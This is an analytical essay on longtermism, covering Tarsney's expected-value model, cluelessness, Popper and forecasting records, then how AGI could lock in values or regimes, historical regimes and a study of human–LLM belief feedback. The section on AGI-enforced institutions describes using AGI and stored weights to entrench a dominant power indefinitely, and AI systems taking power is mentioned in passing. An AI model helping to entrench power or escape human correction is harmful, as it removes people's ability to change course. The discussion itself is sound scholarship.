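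People who doubt that distant effects can be foreseen often make an exception for extinction, because it looks permanent. MacAskill is less sure of the exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances were 50%, the region would have only a 25% chance of staying empty after human extinction. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and calling that an improvement requires judging that humans would do better than their replacements.

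The main evidence that a choice's effects wash out over time is that civilisation has always been in flux. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves wildly until it settles in a slot. This shows that past flux doesn't guarantee future flux. But a roulette wheel is built so that the ball will settle, and whether civilisation could settle depends on whether something could stop the events that undo people's work.

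Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), points out that an effect can fade even if nobody undoes it. If a country abolishes a cruel punishment ten years before it would have done so anyway, the reform may last forever, but the difference it makes lasts ten years. A change makes a lasting difference only if the new state persists and the old one would have persisted without the change. It is easy to make a lasting difference that doesn't matter. For example, someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident it will still be there in a million years.

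Tarsney suspects that effects fade mainly because people don't know how to make them last. Some constitution may be strong enough to resist a passing tyrant and flexible enough to adapt, but nobody knows which one. Someone who knew the chances of every consequence of every act could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

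### A worked example

A cancelling event is anything that erases the difference an act has made. For the adoption of a constitution, this could be a conquest that abolishes it, or a revolution that would have introduced the same constitution anyway. If such events occur at a constant average rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

Suppose cancelling events happen at a rate of 0.1% a year, or once per thousand years on average. The middle column below gives the chance that an effect is still making a difference. The right-hand column gives the chance estimated by someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that cancelling events have stopped for good, and who otherwise expects them at the same rate.

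| Years | Events continue at 0.1% a year | 10% credence that they have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10% |

For the last row, e^(−10) is about 0.0000454, or 0.005%. Allowing for the possibility that events have stopped gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0000454, which is just over 10%. The two people's estimates are nearly the same for the next century but differ by a factor of about 2,200 for the next ten thousand years.

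Nearly all of that final 10% comes from the starting credence. Someone who started with 1% would end with about 1%, so the credence needs evidence from outside the calculation. History provides little, since no period without cancelling events has lasted long enough to study. A credence of zero would also be hard to defend, because it amounts to certainty that no future society could become stable.

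The example also makes the favorable assumption that the events stop at once. If they stop only after 2,000 years, the effect has a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%, of surviving until then, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years falls from 10% to about 1.4%. A 10% chance of stability is therefore a good reason to investigate what might produce it, and perhaps to try steering while doing so takes few resources, but on these figures the attempt would fail at least nine times in ten.

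### Tarsney's model

Tarsney built a fuller version of this calculation to test longtermism, the view that the far future mainly determines what people ought to do now. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he takes as one unit of value. The other would reduce the risk that civilisation will not survive the next thousand years. For this second option, he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years, and he generally picks unfavourable numbers.

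The value of the second option is

EV = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))] × e^(−rt) dt

where the integral runs from a thousand years from now (t = 0) to a final date t_f, and n(x) is the number of stars within distance x of Earth.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| v_e | Value of civilisation on Earth per year | 600,000 units |
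| v_s | Value per settled star per year | 30,000 units |
| s | Speed of expansion into space | A tenth of the speed of light |
| t_l | Start of expansion | t = 0 |
| t_f | Date after which nothing more counts | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | Cancelling events per year | Left open |

The figure for p is an example of his caution. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on survival for a thousand years, the odds would improve by only one percentage point. That is about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys 20,000 of those hours, or two trillionths of the total, so p is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

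If people never leave the solar system, the formula no longer needs the term for stars. Tarsney also brings the final date forward to 500 million years, but unless r is tiny, the result is close to p × v_e / r. The health programme is worth 1, so the two options tie when r equals p × v_e, which is 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. With expansion into space, they tie when r is about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

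| Cancelling events per year | Value with expansion into space | Value without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 0.01 |

The middle column rises steeply because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. If r is the rate of cancelling events, the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so making these events ten times rarer can make the result ten thousand times larger. At the worked example's rate of one cancelling event per thousand years, the health programme is better by a factor of almost 3,000, even with expansion into space.

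Under less cautious assumptions, reducing risk is the better choice even without space travel, as long as cancelling events occur at a rate below 0.6% a year. These assumptions are that $1 million improves the odds of survival by one in ten billion and that the solar system will one day support a hundred times as much value as it does now.

#### Tiny probabilities

Nobody knows the rate r, so Tarsney also asks what happens if people assign probabilities to several values. Suppose someone gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance to expansion into space and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of one event per million years or lower. The chance of both is one in a million. If both held, reducing risk would be worth at least 47 million times as much as the health programme, so even at those odds it is worth at least 47 times as much.

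Some philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical, because a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything that is likely to happen. Tarsney is also somewhat uneasy about it. He thinks that, on some reasonable views, the case for acting on the far future could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic inputs, the case would fail only if one ignored chances as large as one in a hundred million. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some of the more ambitious scenarios might deserve a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their influence completely, but Tarsney considers that overconfident. He concludes that longtermism survives this challenge for people who always maximise expected value, but leaves open whether people should maximise it when the probabilities are so small.

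The problem with a 10% credence is that so little evidence supports it, not that it is fanatical in this sense. People insure their houses against much less likely events.

The model is also about survival, which is a favourable case. Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to be easier to undo, and easier for later generations to make anyway, so r should be higher for them. People who want a particular kind of future, and not just survival, need to make changes of this kind. He also worries that civilisation might last but drift between good and bad conditions, so that saving it would have a lasting effect of no predictable value. He thinks this possibility deserves study.

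### Cluelessness

If the effects of an act faded over time, the unintended ones would disappear along with the intended ones. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that remote consequences generally shrink to nothing, like ripples on a pond, and Moore suggested something similar in *Principia Ethica*. Hilary Greaves explains why this is wrong in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose you help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of your journey and hers, and you each delay or advance other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who does different things and has different descendants, so the number of people affected grows with each generation.

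In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman used this fact to argue against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* break down his argument roughly as follows.

1. Acts that affect who is born have vast consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts affect who is born, and so do a great many trivial ones.
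3. The foreseeable consequences of these acts are therefore a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. If only actual consequences make an act right or wrong, nobody can tell whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust.
5. People can tell that he was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

Someone who doesn't believe in consequentialism can readily accept the conclusion, but anyone who wants to steer the future still has to address the third step.

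Greaves argues that the untraceable effects of a choice almost certainly don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the total behaves like a random walk, in which a person tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. After 10,000 steps the walker is on average about 80 steps from the start, and this average grows with the square root of the number of steps. The difference in value between everything one child does in a lifetime and everything another child would have done very likely exceeds the value of helping an old lady across a road.

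#### Simple and complex cases

Greaves thinks we can still decide whether to help the old lady across the road, even though nobody can know how helping her will turn out. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does. These possibilities cancel out in expected value, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit of helping her. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness.

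The reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its unrestricted form it leads to contradictions. If you know only that a book has a single-coloured cover, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a credence of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics depend on similar reasoning. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argues that giving up the principle would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

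This defence shows that people can make reasonable decisions without foreseeing the distant future, but not that they can steer it. Someone who ignores remote effects because they balance out in expectation still leaves them to chance.

Complex cluelessness arises when people have reasons to expect large, systematic effects in one direction, other reasons to expect them in the opposite direction, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The principle of indifference doesn't justify treating these effects as if they cancel out, because the considerations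 on each side are not symmetrical.

A range of credences can represent such a state of mind. Suppose the long-run effects of a programme are worth either +100 or −100, its immediate benefit is worth 1, and the evidence supports any credence from 40% to 60% that the long-run effects are good. The expected value then lies anywhere between −19 and +21. Greaves considers several rules for choosing in this case. A permissive rule allows both funding the programme and declining to fund it. Under the rule that she thinks best captures people's unease, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible.

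People who try to shape the far future almost always face complex cases, because their plans are meant to have large, systematic effects. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails altogether, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes. Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is, because choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without being paralysed by doubt.

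In *The cluelessness objection*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) argues that the reasons we can see for an act are just as strong when its distant effects are unknown. Saving a life is worth the same however much else may be at stake. Chappell would keep the estimate based on those visible reasons until a sceptic can give a better one. This is sensible advice about bednets, where the immediate benefit is large and well documented. It is much less useful to someone founding an institution to help people in the year 3000, because the visible benefit may be small and the uncertain effects are the whole purpose.

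### Popper and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt long-range predictions in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. He found this belief in Marxism, among other places.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
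2. Nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise rests on logic. Predicting a discovery in full means making it, so a person who could say today exactly what physicists will learn in 2100 would already know it. Popper argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person, a society of scientists or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance.

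The argument rules out any detailed forecast of a society whose path depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. For example, Tarsney notes that most of the threats to human survival that now cause the greatest concern were unimaginable a hundred years ago. Someone planning for humanity's safety in 1900 could not have allowed for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

But Popper accepted that social scientists can make conditional predictions, for example that a price ceiling will cause shortages if nothing else changes. People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its content, as a government does when it pays for cancer research. They can identify things that no discovery is likely to alter, such as the need for energy. Popper's argument also applies only while knowledge is growing, so it would be much weaker in a society that had already discovered nearly everything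 it could.

Popper's conclusion is therefore weaker against steering than against prophecy. A captain can reach port without foreseeing every wave, as long as he can correct his course. The conclusion applies much more strongly to a plan that depends on going uncorrected for a thousand years, and Popper himself preferred small reforms that people can reverse.

### Unawareness

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) considers how unimagined possibilities affect the idea of expected value. A gambler rolling a die doesn't know the result but knows the six possibilities. DiGiovanni argues that people thinking about the far future are in a worse position, because they can't conceive of many of the relevant outcomes and can describe others only coarsely. For example, "humanity settles the galaxy" covers both wonderful and horrifying futures,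 so anyone who gives it a single value has to guess at the mixture.

DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another for the good of everyone it affects, however distant, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give that act the higher expected value. Second, a person whose picture of the consequences is too coarse has no such grounds. Third, everyone's picture is too coarse. The argument concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on the basis of its total consequences.

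DiGiovanni argues that we can't treat the unknown considerations as cancelling out the way we can in the case of the old lady, because each newly discovered consideration is evidence about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. The considerations people discover are also a biased sample, since people tend to notice what interests them. And those who have tried hardest to do good impartially have repeatedly found considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad. DiGiovanni applies the argument to work on AI safety, which is beneficial on some reasonable estimates and harmful on others.

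Even if this conclusion is correct, people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to look after their families. They might also succeed in bringing about a particular distant effect. The medieval king might have excellent grounds to think that his schools will preserve the language, but he would have no justification for believing that the world will be better overall as a result.

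One objection is that people choose well enough in everyday life with incomplete pictures. DiGiovanni answers that a picture is too coarse when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that people planning a holiday also have past success to rely on. This test is reasonable, but applying it takes judgement, and as plans extend beyond ten years there is no obvious point at which nobody can say anything about them. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay evidently also by Chappell, objects that DiGiovanni moves too quickly from "hard to know" to "unknowable". People who think distant effects are unknowable have less reason to investigate them.

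The dispute is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of cluelessness on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, drew 76 essays in August 2026. Elliott Thornley won first place, but the three judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only modest evidence that the argument for cluelessness is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

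### The record of long-range forecasts

Researchers can partly answer some of these questions by checking old forecasts against what happened. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to give probabilities for political and economic events. He compared their accuracy with simple baselines, such as giving every outcome the same chance or assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts did only slightly better than the equal-chance baseline and no better than simple extrapolation. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell toward chance about five years out, but Tarsney points out that the forecasts remained significantly better than chance.

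Tetlock and colleagues examined longer-range forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. But slow change also makes raw accuracy misleading. If 3 countries in 100 acquire nuclear weapons, somebody who answers "no" every time is right 97% of the time without identifying any of the 3.

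A more useful baseline is therefore the accuracy of people without specialist knowledge. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but specialists had no such advantage in predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time for predictions about borders. So some kinds of knowledge remain useful for decades, and we can find out which. But the results depend on a handful of events. The researchers calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and that a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

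Other studies that compare short-term and long-term forecasts also find that the long-term ones are less accurate. Tarsney cites one study of technology forecasts in which the long-term ones did worse than random guesses. But many old forecasts are too vague to score, and few include probabilities. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

The decline in accuracy over twenty-five years doesn't show what happens over a thousand. Accuracy might fall to nothing, or level off for certain subjects, as it does for the weather. Nobody can forecast rain for a particular day next July, but anyone in Europe can predict that July will be warmer than January. Human societies may have features as stable as the seasons, but a study covering a few decades can't identify them.

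These studies also test an easier skill than steering requires. A forecaster only has to say what will happen, while someone steering has to know how the future would differ if they acted otherwise, which no record of forecasts can show. But the studies may understate how well people who are steering could predict, because the forecasters had no power over the outcomes. A homeowner can predict next winter's temperature in the living room far better than the temperature outside, because the homeowner controls the thermostat. People with enough control over a society could likewise make some of their predictions come true, but they would still have to foresee whatever might take that control away from them.

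## How a choice could be made to last

Many rulers have wanted to make some feature of their society permanent, and none has succeeded. Rulers die, their children disagree with them, inventions such as the printing press change society, and neighbours invade. A future choice might last much longer because technology could remove most of these causes of change, perhaps within a few decades of AGI's arrival.

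### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is significantly less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability. They pay particular attention to "global value lock-in". Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt others.

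Suppose two religions are equally likely to become the only one on Earth, until one gains permanent control of every school. If that raises its chance of prevailing to 99%, its victory is locked in from that day, even though most adults may belong to the other religion for another forty years.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in some of the cases that matter most to him, the people in power could change their society at any time but never do. There is also no sharp point at which uncertainty becomes "notable", so lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. MacAskill found while drafting his essay that the word "lock-in" confused people, and he thinks it may lead them to underestimate what they can achieve by changing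 the world's course.

Other definitions depend on something staying the same. *What is lock in* collects several, including one that counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill thinks such definitions include too much or too little, depending on how finely one describes the property. A free and prosperous society that lasted thousands of years could count as locked in even if it changed constantly in other ways, while a society trapped in an endless cycle of booms and crashes might not.

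Society can keep changing under both lock-in, as Finnveden and his colleagues define it, and persistent path-dependence. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China for dominance after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but the world could still be better or worse in the long run because of who won. People could also fix a procedure for revising their values, and that procedure would last while the values changed.

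Values could also become locked in without anyone having chosen them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid any departure from its wishes, or competition in a stable universe could settle on whichever values spread best. Steering would require something like the immortal power, or at least an agreement among several powers, because competition could lock in an evolutionary future just as firmly.

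### Controlling what comes after

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), explains why emperors and dictators who wanted to keep their societies unchanged could not. They aged and died, new generations replaced old ones, droughts and shortages upset their plans, and they could monitor only a small part of what their subjects did. He thinks sufficiently advanced technology could remove or greatly weaken each of these causes of change.

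#### Institutions enforced by AGI

A constitution depends on people to enforce it, but later judges read the text differently, officials take bribes, and soldiers refuse orders. MacAskill, summarising *AGI and Lock-in*, describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop people from building robots that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
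3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original and uses it to check that they still have their original goals.

The fourth step has no good precedent. Judges can study what the drafters of an old constitution wrote, but they cannot ask them about a new case. Here, the drafters would have trained and approved an interpreter that would remain available as long as the copies survived.

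Storing copies also protects against gradual damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the enforcers restore the version most copies share. With three copies, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03%. With seven copies, the chance that at least four are corrupted is about 0.00003%. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Storing copies does not protect against a saboteur who can reach all of them, or against a flaw in the original.

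Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty binding. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of neural weights than anyone has today. MacAskill thinks both sides would often want such treaties, because they would avoid the losses of war.

#### Very long lives

Death has limited how long any ruler's values can dominate. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AGI to imitate him very closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing might also keep rulers alive indefinitely, though it would not let them copy themselves.

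Long life would also strengthen the motive for holding on to power. A dictator who expected to be alive in the year 3000 could plan for it out of self-interest alone, without the concern for an ideology or a dynasty that a mortal dictator would need.

Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. People change their minds during their lives, firms and nations can outlast all their members while changing what they pursue, and software needs constant repair although it never ages. This is a good objection to any argument that relies on long life alone, because an immortal ruler needs no successor but his values may still change over the centuries.

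#### Fixed minds

Strong self-modification, which means precisely altering one's own beliefs and preferences, could prevent even that change. People can now influence their future preferences only clumsily, for example by choosing their friends or meditating. A digital person who understood their own code well enough could edit it directly, and advances in neuroscience might eventually let biological people do something similar.

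MacAskill suggests that a religious zealot might choose to become unable to doubt, or that a party member might prove his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Moderate people could face social pressure to do the same, perhaps by making themselves permanently unable to sympathise with views their community finds abhorrent. Some preferences would last because the people who hold them also want to keep them. For example, a person who wants to obey a certain teacher, and to go on wanting this, has no motive to reverse the change.

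#### Designed successors

Societies have also changed because children don't inherit all their parents' values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers will choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictatorship that chose its citizens' preferences would have little need for secret police because the citizens would sincerely support it, though their contentment wouldn't settle whether the society was good.

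Designed successors could also lock in a democracy's values. According to a saying based on a remark by the physicist Max Planck, science advances one funeral at a time, as younger scientists with better theories replace older ones. If moral progress works the same way, parents who make sure their children share their moral views could unintentionally end it.

### Fewer shocks from outside

People with complete control over their successors could still lose their influence through an invention or an invasion.

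**The end of technological surprise.** New technologies have repeatedly upset existing powers. This would stop at technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything they can. The growth of knowledge, on which Popper's argument against prediction depends, would stop too. Change might slow well before then, as fewer inventions remained to be found. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes, and better engineering would protect them from floods, droughts and disease. But Assadi warns that without new technology, small competitive advantages would have time to add up. The end of technological surprise would therefore help people steer the future only if they had competition under control.

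**Concentrated power.** A singleton would have no outside rivals to force it to change. Even a global dictator could still give up power or think carefully about how to use it, so the outcome would not be settled immediately. MacAskill considers this unlikely, because dictators do not have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them. He also thinks people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so the outcome would probably be worse than if an average person ruled.

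**Lasting defensive advantage.** Strong defences, the last of Assadi's three conditions, would keep territory from changing hands by conquest even if no single power ruled. On Earth, such advantages have been temporary, and attackers eventually found ways past both castles and trenches.

Space might be different, because MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that a star system would be easy to defend. Attackers would have to move their forces across light years, and the defenders would probably see them long in advance. The defenders could keep moving their resources around, or surround the system with dust, which is very destructive to anything travelling close to the speed of light. They could also threaten to destroy whatever the attackers hoped to gain.

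The first division of the stars could then last indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after a burst of AI-driven growth, because minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small probes toward every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. MacAskill adds that fixed borders alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread across them.

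### Lock-in escape velocity

A group does not need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They could then use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine raised their life expectancy faster than they aged, since they would only need to survive until the next improvement rather than until a cure for ageing.

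Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The worked example in the previous section used a constant yearly rate of cancelling events, r. If the rate changes over time, the chance of surviving until time T becomes

S(T) = e^(−∫h(t)dt)

where h(t) is the rate at time t and the integral runs from now until T. The chance of lasting forever is greater than zero only if the integral stays finite however far ahead one looks. A rate that falls in proportion to 1/t falls too slowly for this.

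The table below applies the formula to MacAskill's example, with each period twice as long as the last. In one column, the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in every period. In the other, the chance starts at 10% and halves each period. These percentages are illustrative.

| Periods completed | Total years | 10% risk in every period | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
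| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |
| No end | Forever | 0% | 81% |

Even leaders who never reduce their risk per period are far more likely to last ten thousand years than they would be at the constant risk of 0.1% a year used earlier, which gave them a 0.005% chance. But they are almost certain to lose power eventually. Leaders who do reduce their risk either fail early or last forever, and most of their danger is over within seventy years.

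If MacAskill is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to make an arrangement permanent. The aims could also expand. A group might at first only want to stay in office, and start making particular laws permanent much later. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to stricter ones.

Karnofsky adds that societies that want lock-in have an advantage over those that don't. A society that wants to stay open has to refuse lock-in every time the opportunity arises, while a society that wants lock-in may need only a few years to achieve it. If an open society had a 1% chance of giving in during each decade, it would have a 63% chance of giving in within a thousand years.

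### How much this century might settle

In work published by Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, from terrible to wonderful. It should shrink as events rule out some outcomes or make them less likely.

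MacAskill's estimate that the variance would fall by a third is roughly equivalent to moving from even odds to nearly four to one. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 100², or 2,500. If this century's events raise the chance of one outcome, good or bad, to 79%, the variance falls to 0.79 × 0.21 × 100², or about 1,660, which is a third less. That would be a remarkable amount for one century to settle, but it would leave a great deal open. A fall in variance also isn't good in itself, since a permanent tyranny would reduce it too.

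The figure is MacAskill's overall judgement, not a calculation, and he bases it on several claims. When he wrote in August 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%, and by 2100 at 90%. He thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive growth in technology and industry, in which a small lead could become a decisive one. The leaders would have strong reasons to secure their position at least temporarily, since the same growth would bring new weapons and disruptive ideologies. He also expects that some people would try to get permanent control once it was possible, because people in power have often tried to.

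### Regimes that meant to last forever

The First Emperor of Qin, who united China in 221 BC, planned for his descendants to rule for ten thousand generations. In 213 BC he ordered the burning of most privately owned works of history and philosophy, so that scholars could not use the past to criticise him. He died in 210 BC, and two of his officials forged his instructions to put a weaker son on the throne. Conscripts rebelled the next year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC.

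Later attempts have not done much better. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and required everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The Nazis' "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years. The Khmer Rouge seized Cambodia in 1975 and, as MacAskill recounts, abolished religion. A Vietnamese invasion drove them from the capital in January 1979, and Buddhism is once again the country's state religion.

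Some purges have eliminated an alternative permanently, but preventing new ones from arising seems to be harder. Pope Innocent III began the Albigensian Crusade (1209–1229) against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. But the Catholic Church had wanted a united Christendom, and Protestants divided it two centuries later.

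#### What did last

The Qin dynasty fell quickly, but the Han dynasty, which replaced it, kept much of its administration. Later dynasties also governed largely through officials appointed from the centre. These practices lasted because later rulers found them useful.

Confucianism, one of the schools of thought the First Emperor tried to suppress, lasted too. The Han court adopted it in the second century BC, and candidates for government posts studied the Confucian classics until 1905. It outlived every dynasty that supported it, in part because thousands of teachers and families passed it on, so no single defeat could destroy it. Even foreign conquerors came to rely on officials trained in it.

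It also changed a great deal. From the fourteenth century, candidates learned the classics through the commentaries of Zhu Xi, who lived some 1,600 years after Confucius and added a theory of the cosmos that Confucius never taught. Confucius had hoped to restore the order of the early Zhou kings, which had little in common with a centralised empire staffed through examinations. Like the early Christians, he had a lasting influence without clearly steering the future toward what he wanted. His school was also one of those that survived, whereas Mohism, a rival that was prominent before the Qin unification, had largely died out within a few centuries.

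#### Whether new technology breaks the pattern

The new mechanisms would address some of these failures. The First Emperor would not have needed an heir if he could have lived forever, and robot soldiers would not have rebelled. The Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell to foreign armies, so neither long lives nor loyal robots would have saved them unless they had been strong enough to defeat those armies.

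Removing most causes of change is much less effective than removing all of them. Suppose five independent causes each have a 0.1% chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime's expected lifetime is then about 200 years. Removing four of the causes raises this to about 1,000 years, which is long for a government but tiny compared with the long-run future. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause that technology is least likely to remove. Such competition might disappear under conditions much like Assadi's, for example if the major powers divided the galaxy by treaty, but Karnofsky is not confident that it will.

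History is strong evidence that ambition and ruthlessness are not enough to make a regime last. It is weaker evidence about rulers who don't die and police who cannot disobey, because no regime has had either. History also shows that long-lived traditions have usually survived by adapting to new circumstances, whereas an arrangement that AGI enforced to the letter would have to last without adapting.

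### Beliefs that last without a ruler

AI could also make beliefs permanent without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between people and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model learns what people believe from their writing and feedback, and repeats it to them. People take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from their increased confidence. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden and his colleagues, to mean that a belief becomes dominant and nearly impossible to dislodge.

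#### The mathematical model

The model has N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making new, noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the people. The people mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

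Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on whether

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Everyone eventually arrives at the truth if the product is 1 or less, but the probability that they do is zero if it is greater than 1. Above 1, the repeated evidence grows faster than the new measurements, and in the simulations the group became certain of a false answer. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product past 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Exceeding 1 is harder in a large population than it looks, because people tend to give less weight to each member of a bigger group.

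#### Simulated and real users

The researchers next simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and gave them opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert but that only summarized the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, a wide range of opinions narrowed to near one extreme. In one case, agents who started in two opposing camps were nearly all on the same side after 200 rounds. The agents received no new evidence from the world, and language models may give in to an authority more easily than people do.

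To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart the users' concepts were in the tree. Their main tests used the roughly 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

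| Question | Result for value-laden concepts |
|---|---|
| Did users' concepts become less diverse over time? | Yes with GPT-4, but they became more diverse with GPT-3.5 |
| Did the trend turn downward when a new version replaced an old one? | Yes, at all three changes of version with usable data |
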